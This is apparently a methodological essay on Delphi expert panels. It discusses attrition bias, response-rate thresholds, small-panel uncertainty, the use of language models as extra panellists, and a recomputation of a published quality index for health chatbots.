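| Stroke index | 18 of 20 (90%) | 15 of 18 (83%) | 15 of 18 (83%) | 75% |

*Identification of a Theory-Practice Gap in the Education of Biomedical Scientists* reports a second-round response rate of 92.1%, but only 16 of its 19 participants (84%) answered that round. The organisers had combined both rounds, dividing 35 responses by a possible 38. By that method, the rate would have been 50% even if nobody had answered round two. The overall rate also does not show that both representatives of professional and regulatory bodies had dropped out.

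Organisers can avoid the problem by calculating every round's response rate from the same group of people. *Resolving Challenges in HIV Cure–Related Research* gives the responses in its second, third and fourth rounds as 46, 48 and 48 out of 56 panelists. *Beyond the canvas*, a 2026 Delphi on artistic giftedness, lists a third-round response of 96.4% and a cumulative retention of 89.2% in the same table.

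### Two dissenters leave

Suppose 16 experts rate the criterion "The chatbot ends every answer by advising the user to see a doctor", and the organisers require 75% to call it essential. In round one, 11 experts (69%) do so, and the criterion fails. Two of the five dissenters are patients, who comment that people stop reading a warning that appears every time. Neither returns the second questionnaire. The other 14 repeat their ratings, so the criterion passes with 11 out of 14 (79%).

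No panelist changed their mind, but agreement rose from 69% to 79% because some of those who disagreed dropped out. The response rate was still 88%, well above the customary 70%, and a reader who saw only these figures would assume that the feedback had persuaded somebody.

With a 75% threshold, an item supported by 11 of 16 experts (69%) fails, but it passes if two dissenters leave, because support among the rest is 11 of 14 (79%). If two experts leave for reasons unrelated to their opinions, the chance that both are dissenters is one in 12 (10 of the 120 possible pairs). A questionnaire with 12 such items would therefore have, on average, one that passed only because of dropout, and more if dissenters are more likely than others to leave. Dropout can also make an item fail. If 12 of 16 experts support it (75%) and two supporters leave, support falls to 10 of 14 (71%).

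### What the 50% and 70% marks are worth

A high response rate shows that the experts were willing to answer, but it doesn't measure the quality of their judgement. They may have had time, cared about the topic, known the organisers or received payment. In *An Italian Delphi consensus on the epidemiology, characteristics, and management* of a rare kidney disease, all 17 panelists completed both rounds. The drug company Novartis paid them a reimbursement fee, and the organisers sent regular reminders. *The COMET Handbook* mentions a Delphi with no attrition, whose organisers had approached fewer than ten experts they already knew. The organisers of an index for health chatbots also report a 100% response.

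Experts who don't answer may be as competent as those who do. An expert in demand has less time for questionnaires, and one who thinks the items are badly chosen may see no point in rating them again.

The customary thresholds also vary. Some organisers accept 50%. The study of biomedical scientists cites 70% as the level needed for rigour. *The COMET Handbook* suggests about 80% in each stakeholder group, but notes that there is no guidance on the matter. *Developing a Core Outcome Set and a Core Outcome Measurement Set*, a 2025 protocol on physical restraint in intensive care, calls attrition of up to 20% generally acceptable, but says there is no strict threshold. Shang gives 40% as the typical minimum for ordinary surveys.

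A Delphi panel isn't a sample of a larger population, so a response-rate threshold meant for surveys has no obvious meaning for it. Dropout matters if it could have changed a verdict. The table starts with 20 experts and a 75% consensus rule. It assumes the worst case, in which everyone who leaves is a dissenter and nobody else changes their rating.

| Experts who stay | Retention | Supporters needed to pass | Lowest first-round support that could pass |
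|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90% | 14 | 70% |
| 16 | 80% | 12 | 60% |
| 14 | 70% | 11 | 55% |
| 10 | 50% | 8 | 40% |

At 50% retention, a criterion that most of the original panel rejected could pass. At 70%, a criterion could pass with support from just over half of the original panel. Even at 90%, dropout could produce a false consensus on a criterion near the threshold.

The response-rate thresholds are weaker still when organisers apply them to each round separately, because losses accumulate. If 70% of the remaining people respond in each of three rounds, only 34% of those invited are left. In *Individuals vs. BARD*, an experiment with an online system for group reasoning, about 10% of participants left each week, and half had gone after six rounds.

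### Who leaves

In recent Delphis on reporting guidelines, 61% to 93% of the people invited responded, and attrition was 11% to 33%, according to Manyara and colleagues. Shang cites a wider range of attrition, from 0% to 92%, in classic Delphis. In Gargon and colleagues' 31 studies, the second-round response rate ranged from 45% to 100% and was about 80% or higher in 25 of them.

Gargon and colleagues compared existing Delphi studies and found lower response rates when the questionnaire was longer or the panel larger. Response was 1.4 percentage points lower with ten extra items and four points lower with 50 extra panel members. Because they only compared existing studies, something else about the long questionnaires may explain the difference. One Delphi with 148 items still had an 86% response rate, and one with nine items had 52%.

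Panellists from some professions drop out more often than others. In *Acute otitis externa*, a Delphi on ear infections, all 27 trainee ear, nose and throat specialists who answered round one also finished round three, but only eight of the 14 general practitioners did. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the three experts who left after round one were all nurses who worked in ageing care rather than chronic disease management. The index was meant to assess older patients, so the 83% response rate rather understates this loss.

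Uneven losses change the balance of the panel. *Core outcomes in neonatology*, a Delphi on research with newborn babies, had these numbers of people completing each round:

| Group | Round one | Round three | Still answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents and patients | 111 | 53 | 48% |
| Nurses and allied professionals | 44 | 33 | 75% |
| Doctors | 74 | 59 | 80% |
| Researchers | 31 | 28 | 90% |

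Parents and patients fell from 43% of respondents in round one to 31% in round three. Their average ratings in round one correlated at only 0.51 with the doctors', compared with 0.96 between doctors and researchers, so the groups that stayed were also the ones that rated items alike. If half of the parents and patients and 80% of everyone else support an item, and nobody changes their mind, support in a pooled vote would rise from 67% to 71%, enough to pass a 70% threshold. Counting each group separately avoids this problem, though a group's result can still shift if its own dissenters leave.

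### Do leavers hold different opinions?

*Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* conjectures that people with minority opinions may be more likely to drop out. Rowe, Wright and McColl found this tendency in their experiment on changes of judgement. Few organisers of real Delphis have checked for it. When *The COMET Handbook* appeared in 2017, its contributors knew of only one study of outcomes for medical trials that had tested for attrition bias.

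The pharmacogenetics checklist panel kept 52 of its 71 participants. Its organisers calculated each person's average rating in round one and used a chart to compare the averages of those who left with those who stayed. The distributions looked similar, and the organisers concluded that there was no evidence of attrition bias. However, comparing averages can miss large differences on individual items. Someone who rates one item 9 and another 1 has the same average as someone who rates both 5. The two patients in the chatbot example could oppose the advice to see a doctor, support everything else, and still have typical averages. The organisers published the anonymised ratings, so others could still compare the groups item by item.

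In the study on home-based treatment for young people, 36 of the 74 first-round participants left. The organisers found no significant difference between the first-round ratings of leavers and stayers, but they used a strict significance level of 0.001 to allow for the number of comparisons. With groups this small, such a test would reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which is very large for a rating scale. These two studies therefore give some reassurance that leavers do not differ drastically from stayers, but they can't rule out differences large enough to change the verdict on particular items.

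### Inviting everybody again

Boel and colleagues tested whether organisers should keep inviting people who miss a round. They randomly divided 188 experts and 188 patients into two equal groups. One group was invited to a round only if they had answered the previous one, and the other was invited to every round. After round three, 46% of the first group had answered the final questionnaire, compared with 61% of the second.

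These figures partly reflect latecomers. Boel and colleagues' counts imply that 29 of the 116 people in the 61% had not answered round one. Among people who answered both the first and last rounds, retention was 79% (87 of 110) with repeated invitations and 70% (86 of 122) without, so latecomers explain only part of the gain. The latecomers had also seen the group's averages before rating any items, so we can't tell what they would have answered independently.

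The two halves chose the same outcomes with one exception. Symptoms outside the joints and spine reached 73% among people invited to every round, passing the 70% threshold, but only 61% in the other half. Boel and colleagues conclude that the invitation method doesn't influence the final result. That is broadly true, but the two methods would have led to different published lists. They ran no significance tests, and with 86 and 116 respondents, chance could produce this gap. Inviting everybody to every round is still sensible because it gives dissenters a chance to return, as long as the organisers also report the results for people who answered all the rounds.

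Organisers can also reduce losses. *The COMET Handbook* recommends personal reminders that include the current response rate, telephone calls, an acknowledgement in the publication, and more time if answers are slow. The protocol on physical restraint adds avoiding holiday periods to this list. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* suggests sending round one only to people who have already agreed to take part. This improves retention partly because people who decline beforehand count against uptake instead. It may still help, because they decline before seeing whether the group disagrees with them.

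### Four checks for attrition bias

**Organisers should compare leavers' ratings with stayers' ratings on each item.** They should look at the size of the differences as well as the p-values. *Development of a core outcome set for congenital pulmonary airway malformations*, a Delphi protocol for a lung condition, specifies a comparison of leavers and stayers within each stakeholder group after every round. In the chatbot example, both leavers were dissenters, compared with three of the 14 stayers. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of 0.08, so an organiser using the usual 0.05 threshold would report no significant difference, although the two departures reversed the verdict.

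Recalculating each round's consensus using only the panelists who completed both rounds separates changes of opinion from changes in panel membership. *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data*, a protocol that invites everyone to both rounds, also includes a plan to check whether the chosen items would differ if only some respondents were counted.

**Count every leaver as a dissenter.** The formula is

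worst-case agreement = 100% × (supporters in the last round) ÷ (people who answered round one)

The table applies the last two checks to the chatbot criterion.

| Ratings | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All 16 experts, round one | 69% |
| The 14 stayers, round one | 79% |
| The 14 stayers, round two | 79% |
| Round two, with both leavers as dissenters | 69% |

Agreement among the panelists who stayed was already 79% in round one, so the whole rise came from other panelists dropping out. Under the worst-case count, the criterion would need 12 of the 14 remaining votes to pass.

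If an item passes even when everyone who left is counted as a non-supporter, dropout can't explain its success. If it fails, dropout may or may not be responsible. This test becomes too harsh when many people leave, because once more than a quarter of the panel has gone, even an item with unanimous support among those remaining fails a 75% rule. A fairer estimate then uses each leaver's last rating, assuming they would not have changed it. For items that narrowly failed, organisers can count the leavers as supporters to see whether dropout might have caused the failure.

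**Publish a participant flow table.** For the chatbot panel, it might look like this:

| Group | Invited | Answered round one | Answered round two | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 12 | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Doctors | 10 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Patients | 8 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Total | 30 | 16 | 14 | 88% |

A reader can see that half of the patients left, which the total of 88% does not show. The table should keep the organisers' original groups. *Core Rehabilitation Outcome Set for Single Sided Deafness (CROSSSD) study* plans to consider merging stakeholder groups if fewer than ten people in one of them respond, but a table of the merged groups would not show the loss that prompted the merger.

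Organisers can also report people's reasons for leaving, where they give them. In *Beyond the canvas*, five of the nine people who left after round one cited a lack of time, three had personal reasons and one had lost interest. Nobody cited disagreement with the group, but people may find it easier to say they are busy. The organisers of the chatbot panel should therefore publish the patients' comments about warnings, even though the patients can no longer vote on them.

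## What a small panel can and cannot support

Dropout shrinks panels that are often already small. Manyara and colleagues cite a review in which most Delphi studies had fewer than 20 participants, or at most 40. In a group that small, one vote can decide whether a criterion passes, and the organisers' choice of whom to invite can matter even more.

### One vote in fifteen

In a panel of 15, each vote is worth 6.7 percentage points, so a criterion passes a 75% rule with 12 supporters (80%) and fails with 11 (73%). Whether the test includes a criterion can therefore depend on one panelist who hesitated between rating it 3 and 4.

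A confidence interval gives an idea of how uncertain such a percentage is. The Wilson interval suits small groups. If a share p of m experts supports an item, then

centre = (p + z² ÷ 2m) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ m)

half-width = z × √( p(1 − p) ÷ m + z² ÷ 4m² ) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ m)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 of 15, the centre is 0.74 and the half-width 0.19, so the interval runs from 55% to 93%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p) ÷ m), gives 60% to just over 100%. For a unanimous vote it gives an interval with no width at all, as if 15 people could prove that nobody anywhere disagrees.

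| Vote | Agreement | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 12 of 15 | 80% | 55% to 93% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| 48 of 60 | 80% | 68% to 88% |
| 232 of 290 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

If 80% of a panel supports an item, the panel needs about 290 members for the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 75%. With 15 members, the interval lies above 75% only if the vote is unanimous.

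The formula assumes that the 15 panellists were drawn at random from a large population, and it gives the range of support in that population that could plausibly have produced 12 supporters. Delphi organisers pick their experts, so the interval is not a margin of error for "AI experts" or "doctors". It is still useful because other people usually met the same entry criteria but were never asked or were too busy to reply. If those people are much like the panellists, the interval shows roughly how much the result depended on who happened to take part.

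Organisers should calculate the interval from first-round ratings, which are still independent. Its width is a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, since it leaves out any bias in the choice of experts. The exception is a panel that includes almost everyone qualified. If only 18 people have ever run a certain kind of safety test and 15 of them are on the panel, few others could have changed the result, and the interval is too wide.

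### What resampling can show

In *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel* (2005), Akins, Tolson and Cole tested whether a small panel gives stable answers. They had run a Delphi in which 23 American experts on health care quality and patient safety rated 54 items from 1 to 4. To check for bias in such a small group, they used a *bootstrap*. A computer draws 23 ratings at random from the original 23, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some experts' ratings appear more than once and others not at all. It records the mean of the new set, then repeats the process, in this case 1,000 times and then 2,000 times.

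The resampled means centred on the original means, and the standard deviations fell sharply, from 0.57 to 0.12 for the first item. Akins and colleagues concluded that the answers of a small, similarly trained panel were stable.

Neither result supports that conclusion. The average of many resampled means is always close to the original mean, even if the panel is unreliable. The figure 0.12 is the spread of the panel's mean, while 0.57 is the spread of individual ratings, so the comparison is not evidence of stability. Dividing 0.57 by the square root of 23 gives 0.12 without any resampling. The confidence interval for the first item also shrank, from 3.39–3.88 to 3.63–3.65, but only because the computer drew so many resampled sets. Drawing a million would have narrowed it further with the same number of experts.

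The relevant intervals are those for the original 23 experts. For 28 of the 54 items, they include values both below and above 3 on the four-point scale, so the ratings don't establish whether similar experts would have rated those items above or below 3. Resampling the 23 experts' ratings also can't show how another expert would have rated the items.

The study has nevertheless influenced advice on panel size. Shang cites it as suggesting that 23 participants give stable responses over several rounds, although Akins and colleagues used only first-round ratings. Shang calls it a single dated study and warns that a panel of 10 can be highly unstable, but still recommends 8 to 23 panellists.

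Manyara and colleagues ran a better test, because they could compare small samples with large panels. They took the first-round ratings from three health surveys, two on checklists for reporting trials and one on outcomes for burn care. For each sample size from 20 to 500, they drew 1,000 random samples and counted the items whose median exactly matched the full survey's. The table shows the typical share of medians that matched.

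| Sample size | Surrogate outcomes (175 people, 22 items) | Social and psychological trials (333 people, 77 items) | Burn care (553 people, 88 items) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 61% | 73% | 67% |
| 40 | 77% | 71% | 81% | 76% |
| 60 | 82% | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| 80 | 86% | 81% | 86% | 84% |
| 200 | 91% | 88% | 91% | 90% |

The average for 20 people is 68% in their text and 67% in their table. They recommend 60 to 80 participants because the average reaches 80% with 60 people, and every survey reaches 80% with 80 people. They also cite a similar analysis of 90 people who ranked research priorities in child health, in which the order settled at 45 to 55 people.

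Under an exact-match test on a nine-point scale, a median of 7 in the sample and 8 in the full survey counts as a failure, although both fall in the "critical" band and would usually lead to the same decision. Samples therefore probably reproduce the full survey's decisions more often than its exact medians.

Manyara and colleagues also counted how many items reached consensus. The average barely changed, from 69% of items in samples of 20 to 68% in samples of 500. This offers only limited reassurance, because two samples can reach consensus on the same number of items but not the same ones. The number also varied a good deal from sample to sample. For the survey with 77 items, the middle half of the counts spanned about 12 items in samples of 20, compared with about four in samples of 500.

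The study included no panels smaller than 20, though many panels on AI are that small. Only 19 people answered the second round of the policy Delphi on EU regulation, and 11 voted on one measure of restored blood flow in START. The average share of medians reproduced falls by nine points when the panel shrinks from 40 people to 20, so it is presumably lower still at 12 or 15, but the study gives no figure for those sizes.

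For a single stakeholder group, Manyara and colleagues suggest that 20 to 30 people may be enough. In samples of that size, 64% to 77% of the medians matched. They call this "moderate" replicability and argue that groups tend to agree on most items anyway. For an organiser who publishes each group's results separately, this means between a quarter and a third of the medians would probably differ with another draw of people.

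### Asking a second panel

A few researchers have convened a real second panel instead of simulating one by resampling. Two panels can reach different verdicts by chance alone. Suppose 80% of a large pool of experts supports an item, and organisers draw two random panels of 15 from that pool. If consensus requires 12 supporters, each panel has a 65% chance of reaching it, so the two reach opposite verdicts about 46% of the time. If 95% of the pool supports the item, they differ only about 1% of the time. Panels should therefore disagree mostly on items with support near the threshold.

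Duffield (1993), in *The Delphi technique*, asked two panels of nurses in management or management education which skills a first-line nurse manager needs. The panels agreed on whether to keep or reject 156 of 168 skills (93%). Whether that is high agreement depends on how many skills each panel kept. Two panels that each independently rejected a random 5% of a list would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of it on average.

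Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two panels in the example matched on 95% of the list, kappa would be only (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.47. Kappa is low because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when almost everyone accepts the items.

*The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures* (Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues, 1998) is the most careful test of whether different panels reach the same judgments. It studied the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, a relative of the Delphi that combines questionnaires with a structured meeting. Specialist societies nominated experts, and the researchers drew three panels of nine for each of two procedures, using stratified random sampling to give the panels a similar mix of specialities. The panels worked separately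 and rated from 1 to 9 how appropriate the procedure was for the same set of patient descriptions.

| Judgement | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring blood flow to the heart is inappropriate | 94% to 96% | 0.52 |
| Restoring blood flow to the heart is necessary | 92% to 93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70% to 88% | 0.51 |

The top two rows have almost the same percentage agreement but very different kappas, probably because the panels called few heart procedures inappropriate and many necessary. Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to real patients. The share of operations that counted as inappropriate varied by 100%, so it was about twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's, while the share that counted as necessary varied by 20%. The researchers concluded that the method was "far from perfect"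 and that doctors should not rely on the criteria alone to treat individual patients.

A later review that Shekelle co-wrote, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012), is more favourable. The two judgements are compatible, since criteria can be good enough to compare hospitals but too unreliable to decide one patient's treatment. The same distinction applies to choosing tests for a chatbot. Two panels might agree on 95% of the criteria, yet the same chatbot could pass one set and fail the other if the remaining criteria concern situations that users meet every day.

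Kastein (1993), in *Delphi, the Issue of Reliability*, considered comparisons between parallel Delphis "not very effective or informative" and preferred the intraclass correlation, a measure of how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between items. It needs only one panel. From the correlation r between two typical experts, a standard formula predicts how closely the average ratings of two similar panels of m experts would correlate:

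correlation between panels = m × r ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With r = 0.2 and 15 experts, the panel's average rating has a reliability of 0.79, so experts who agree weakly can still produce a fairly repeatable average. With eight experts, the reliability falls to 0.67.

Kastein's method requires roughly normally distributed ratings, but Delphi ratings often bunch at the top of the scale. It also predicts the answers of a second panel recruited in the same way, which is easier than predicting those of a panel recruited differently. Parallel panels cost more, but they can reveal unexpected disagreement. Nello and colleagues' two random groups approved 20 and 13 of the same 28 statements, so their decisions can have matched on at most 21.

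### When a small panel is enough

In some fields there are few experts to ask. Akins and colleagues needed people who knew both patient safety and a particular set of quality standards, and they estimated that about 100 people in the United States qualified. Their 23 panellists were almost a quarter of the field. A small field also needs a smaller sample. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for estimating a share p to within a margin E, and mention a correction for small populations:

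n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ E²

To estimate support of around 80% to within ten points, an organiser would need 62 experts chosen at random from a very large field. If only 100 people qualify, the finite population correction reduces that to 39.

Naqvi and colleagues do not recommend this formula for Delphis. They write that choosing a panel's size is "not a power calculation" and that organisers should justify the size by the range of expertise the panel needs. They suggest about 10 to 30 experts for a homogeneous panel and from 30 up to 60 or 90 for one with several stakeholder groups. They describe such benchmarks as illustrative reference points, not minimum requirements.

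Experts with similar training tend to give similar ratings, so the average of a few resembles the average of many. Akins and colleagues use this argument to support small, strictly selected panels. The argument holds for repeatability but not for accuracy, because people with the same training can share the same mistake.

A small panel is most useful when the organisers want reasons more than votes. In the invented example of a chatbot that admits uncertainty, a single expert, J, found the flaw in the item, and 50 more votes would not have strengthened the objection.

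Speed and Metwally (2025) used this argument to defend panels of six in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*. They asked senior experts on insomnia, endurance running and strength training to explain every rating, and sorted the explanations into seven types, such as evidence-based, practical or dependent on the person. In all three panels, the sixth expert added detail but no new type of reasoning and no new condition on the advice, which researchers call *saturation*.

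The explanations stopped being new within the six-person panel, which is reasonable evidence that six well-chosen people can cover the main arguments. However, the same facilitator coded the explanations and judged when nothing new was appearing, and we can't tell from six people what a seventh would have added. A small group of experts might also run out of new explanations quickly because they all learned the same things.

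Saturation does not make the votes precise, either. In a panel of six, one vote changes the level of agreement by about 17 percentage points. Speed and Metwally call agreement of 75% or more "strong" and 67% to 74% "operational". With six voters, only four out of six falls in the second band. They also use a "conditional" category for items where ratings differ but the explanations share conditions that reconcile them. The facilitator decided which items belonged there. In the strength-training study, 94 of the 159 items were conditional and 60 were strong. The panel's arguments may be a good basis for training advice, but the 94 conditional items did not qualify by passing a vote threshold.

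### The choice of whom to invite

A panel's random error is inversely proportional to the square root of its size, so organisers need four times as many experts to halve it. Adding experts chosen in the same way doesn't reduce selection bias.

Suppose half the people whose judgement matters for a hospital chatbot are software engineers and half are nurses. If 90% of the engineers and 50% of the nurses support a criterion, overall support is 70% and the criterion should fail a 75% rule. But the organisers recruit through a software conference, so four fifths of their panel are engineers and expected support is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. If they recruited 1,500 people the same way, support would still be about 82%. The 95% confidence interval would narrow to between 80% and 84%, which would make the result look more trustworthy, but it would still be about 12 points too high.

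More rounds don't help, because the same people answer each time. If the nurses see that most of the panel supports the criterion, some may shift towards supporting it, which moves the result further from 70%.

*Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compared three panels that rated 2,894 descriptions of patients. One panel consisted entirely of ophthalmologists, who perform the operation. The other two mixed specialities, and one of these met while the other answered by post. The study also matched 1,020 real operations to the descriptions.

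| Panel | Descriptions in which surgery would be overuse | Real operations rated appropriate | Real operations rated inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists only | 0.4% | 92% | 0.1% |
| Mixed, met in person | 6.6% | 92% | 1.9% |
| Mixed, by post | 7.3% | 70% | 3.5% |

The two mixed panels found overuse in more than 15 times as many descriptions as the ophthalmologists did. The mixed panels agreed closely with each other, although one met and the other did not, which suggests that the difference came from the members' specialities. The ophthalmologists may have known better when surgery helps, or they may have been reluctant to call their own work unnecessary, and adding more of them would not have shown which explanation was right.

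The panels' verdicts on the real operations also differed with how the panel was run. The mixed panel that met rated 92% of them appropriate, the same as the ophthalmologists, while the postal panel rated 70% appropriate. Two panels with different views could give the same overall figure because few of the patients had the kind of case on which specialists and others disagreed. An organiser who tests two panels only on ordinary examples could likewise miss a difference in their views.

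For an AI evaluation, the equivalent of the ophthalmologists would be a panel of people who build the systems. They know how the systems work, but they also have a stake in what counts as a failure.

### Checks and more careful wording

Organisers can show how fragile a verdict is by reporting how many votes would have to change to reverse it. They can also bootstrap the panel and report how often the item passes across the resamples. The table gives both figures for a panel of 15 experts and a 75% rule.

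| Supporters | Verdict | Changed votes needed to reverse it | Resampled panels in which it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Passes | 4 | 100% |
| 14 | Passes | 3 | 99% |
| 13 | Passes | 2 | 87% |
| 12 | Passes | 1 | 65% |
| 11 | Fails | 1 | 40% |
| 10 | Fails | 2 | 21% |

The items with 11 and 12 supporters received opposite verdicts, but their figures are closer to each other than to those of the clear cases. It would be sensible to list both as borderline and settle them through discussion or another panel.

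Another common check, *leave-one-out*, repeats the analysis with each expert removed in turn. It can mislead when the result is a pass or a fail. An item with 12 supporters out of 15 passes no matter who is removed, because support becomes either 11 of 14 (79%) or 12 of 14 (86%). The item therefore looks robust, even though it would fail if one supporter changed their vote. An item with 11 supporters out of 15 fails, but it passes if any one of the four dissenters is removed.

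Leave-one-out analysis works better for averages and weights. Suppose 14 experts give criterion A a 5 and one gives it a 1, while 12 give criterion B a 5 and three give it a 4. The means are 4.73 and 4.80, so B ranks higher. Without the expert who gave A a 1 and B a 5, the means are 5.00 and 4.79, and A ranks higher. Organisers shouldn't delete that expert's ratings, but they should say that the order depends on one person.

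For a whole index system, the bootstrap should resample experts, not individual ratings, so that each person's answers stay together. The organisers recalculate every verdict and weight for each resampled panel and publish the range of the weights. If the panel has quotas for different professions, they should resample within each profession. Akins and colleagues warn that the bootstrap may be inaccurate with fewer than 20 people. Resampling also can't add disagreement that no expert expressed, so a unanimous item passes every time, even though the lower end of the Wilson interval for 15 out of 15 is 80%.

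A second panel can test more than any recalculation of the first panel's ratings. Organisers with 30 experts can split them at random into two panels of 15, keep their feedback separate, and compare the verdicts before pooling the final ratings. This measures random error and shows whether feedback led the two groups in different directions. Testing the effect of how the experts were chosen requires a different team to recruit the second panel through different channels. Because this is expensive, a team might have the second panel rate only the borderline and most heavily weighted criteria.

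Results for each profession help for the same reason, but the subgroups in a panel of 15 are very small. With three nurses, "67% of nurses agreed" means that two people agreed, so counts are less misleading than percentages.

The last remedy is to write claims that the panel can support.

| What happened | Too strong | What the panel supports |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 15 rated a criterion essential | "Experts agree that the criterion is essential" | "12 of the 15 experts we invited rated it essential, and one changed vote would have reversed the verdict" |
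| Two criteria had means of 4.55 and 4.48 | "The first is more important" | "The panel rated both highly and did not clearly separate them" |
| 16 of the 20 proposed criteria passed | "These are the 16 qualities that matter" | "The panel accepted 16 of the 20 qualities we proposed" |

### Language models as extra panellists

Because experts are scarce, some researchers have added language models to their panels or used them in place of experts. *PSI-DELPHI* (Khan and Prithula, 2025) used three models as the entire panel: Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3. Each model scored from 5 to 10 how strongly rules on AI in education should protect people, the truthfulness of knowledge, society, data, educational processes and institutions. Each then received the others' scores and reasons anonymously and scored again. Khan and Prithula report a Kendall's W of 0.984 in the first round and 0.996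 in the second, which they interpret as near-complete consensus, though three raters ranking at random would average 0.33.

The first-round figure appears to be based on miscopied scores. The reasons printed for one model, Rater 2, are in the wrong rows. For example, its comment about schools is in the data row, and its comment about privacy is in the processes row. Its second-round notes also give its first-round scores on the last five items as 8, 9, 6, 5 and 7, but the chart shows 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. If the notes are right, correcting the scores lowers the first-round W to 0.88, after allowing for ties, and the intraclass correlation from 0.92 to 0.75.

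After one round of feedback, Rater 2's scores matched Rater 1's on five of the six items, and Rater 1 had not changed any scores. All three models now ranked the items in the same order, so W should be exactly 1. If the feedback contained the copying error, the models converged in response to averages that were partly wrong.

Khan and Prithula showed that three models can be brought to agree on weights, but they did not compare the models with human experts, so we don't know whether those weights are good. They recommend using the method for early scoping and sensitivity analysis, followed by human experts in high-stakes decisions. They also present the high weight for truthfulness as a challenge to existing approaches to regulation, but three models answering one prompt are weak evidence for that.

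Speed and Metwally, who both worked at Google Research, did make the comparison, in a Google-funded study of Google's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first test, the model had to reproduce the conclusions of six published consensus documents using only evidence from before each one. They report full alignment on 38 of 40 statements (95%) in their results section, but on 84% of 32 statements in their discussion. The documents date from 2012 to 2024, so the model may have learned their conclusions in training, and telling it to use only older evidence wouldn't remove that knowledge.

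In the second test, Gemini and six sleep specialists answered 20 questions about insomnia. On 19 of them, Gemini's answer fell in the same band (agree, neutral or disagree) as the majority's. The questions came from an earlier Delphi whose recommendations had reached at least 75% agreement, so a respondent who agreed with nearly everything might have scored almost as well. Kappa would have helped here too. On the remaining question, about a newer class of sleeping drug, the specialists worried about long-term data, while Gemini endorsed the drug without reservation.

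Gemini also gave a narrower range of reasons than the specialists. It never used three of their seven types of reasoning: experience, practical constraints, and how advice should change over time. Later models may do better. Speed and Metwally present the model as support for human experts, not as a replacement.

A better model would still not be a crowd. Because questioning a model is cheap, an organiser could run one a hundred times and report a panel of 100. The runs would share the same training and therefore the same errors. Naqvi and colleagues give the correction that researchers use for pupils in one classroom, whose results resemble each other. Dividing the number of answers by this correction gives the number of independent answers they are worth:

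effective number = m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If the correlation r between two answers is 0.8, 100 runs of the model are equivalent to 1.25 independent experts, and so are 1,000 runs. If r is 0.5, no number of runs is equivalent to more than two. Asking the model to play a nurse in one run and a lawyer in the next may lower r, but it can't give the model the experience of either. Models from different companies are somewhat more independent, though they learn from much of the same text.

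The formula applies to people as well. If the errors of 15 experts with the same training correlate at 0.1, they are worth about six independent experts. With a human panel, though, organisers can recruit people with other backgrounds, who have seen things the first group has not.

Organisers can use language models before the first round to find ambiguous wording and list objections that the questionnaire should cover. They might also publish a model's ratings in a separate column, as long as those ratings don't count towards the threshold. When a panel is choosing tests for AI systems, another reason to keep the model's ratings separate is that its developer's products may be among those tested.

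## A published AI index recomputed

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, built an index for judging chatbots that ask people about their symptoms and advise them. They chose the criteria in two Delphi rounds and weighted them with the analytic hierarchy process. The index has three primary indicators: health consultation capability, user experience, and ethics and compliance. These divide into seven secondary and 28 tertiary indicators, such as the accuracy of treatment recommendations and the presence of a disclaimer.

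The study's main strength is that readers can check it. For every item in both rounds, Liao and colleagues published the mean, SD and CV of three ratings: importance, feasibility (how easily an evaluator could collect the data) and sensitivity (how much the item influences the assessment). They also list the changes they made after round one, with a reason for each. Their appendices contain both questionnaires, including a definition, an evaluation method and scoring rules for every tertiary indicator.

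### Who answered

Between November 2024 and February 2025, 16 experts answered round one and 15 answered round two. Of the final 15, seven worked in health management and policy, two in hospital management, two in health law, one in computer science, one in medical ethics and two in other fields.

The list has no category for patients, and the entry criteria would have excluded most of them. Experts needed five years of professional experience, active work related to health chatbots, and either a postgraduate degree or a professional title of at least intermediate level. The user experience part of the index, which Liao and colleagues designed to represent patients, received only 11% of the weight. They suggest that experts put safety and function first because the products are still at an early stage. The make-up of the panel may also explain the low weight, and the published figures aren't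 enough to tell the two explanations apart.

The panel's authority coefficient, 0.84 in both rounds, doesn't show how well the 14 people from outside computer science could judge an item such as hallucination, a language model's tendency to make things up. The organisers held two meetings before recruitment to introduce health chatbots and explain the evaluation methods. This probably helped people understand the questions, but some experts may have heard the organisers' views before giving their first ratings.

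Four of the ten authors work for Xiaohe Health, part of ByteDance, and the article cites the company's Xiaohe AI Doctor as an example of the chatbots the index covers. Two of the seven people who drafted the items worked in the industry. Liao and colleagues declare no conflicts of interest. A Chinese public foundation funded the study, a university researcher did the statistics, and nothing in the results suggests that the company influenced them. But a developer's staff helped write criteria that could be used to judge its product, and Liao and colleagues should have declared this instead of leaving readers to infer it from the affiliations.

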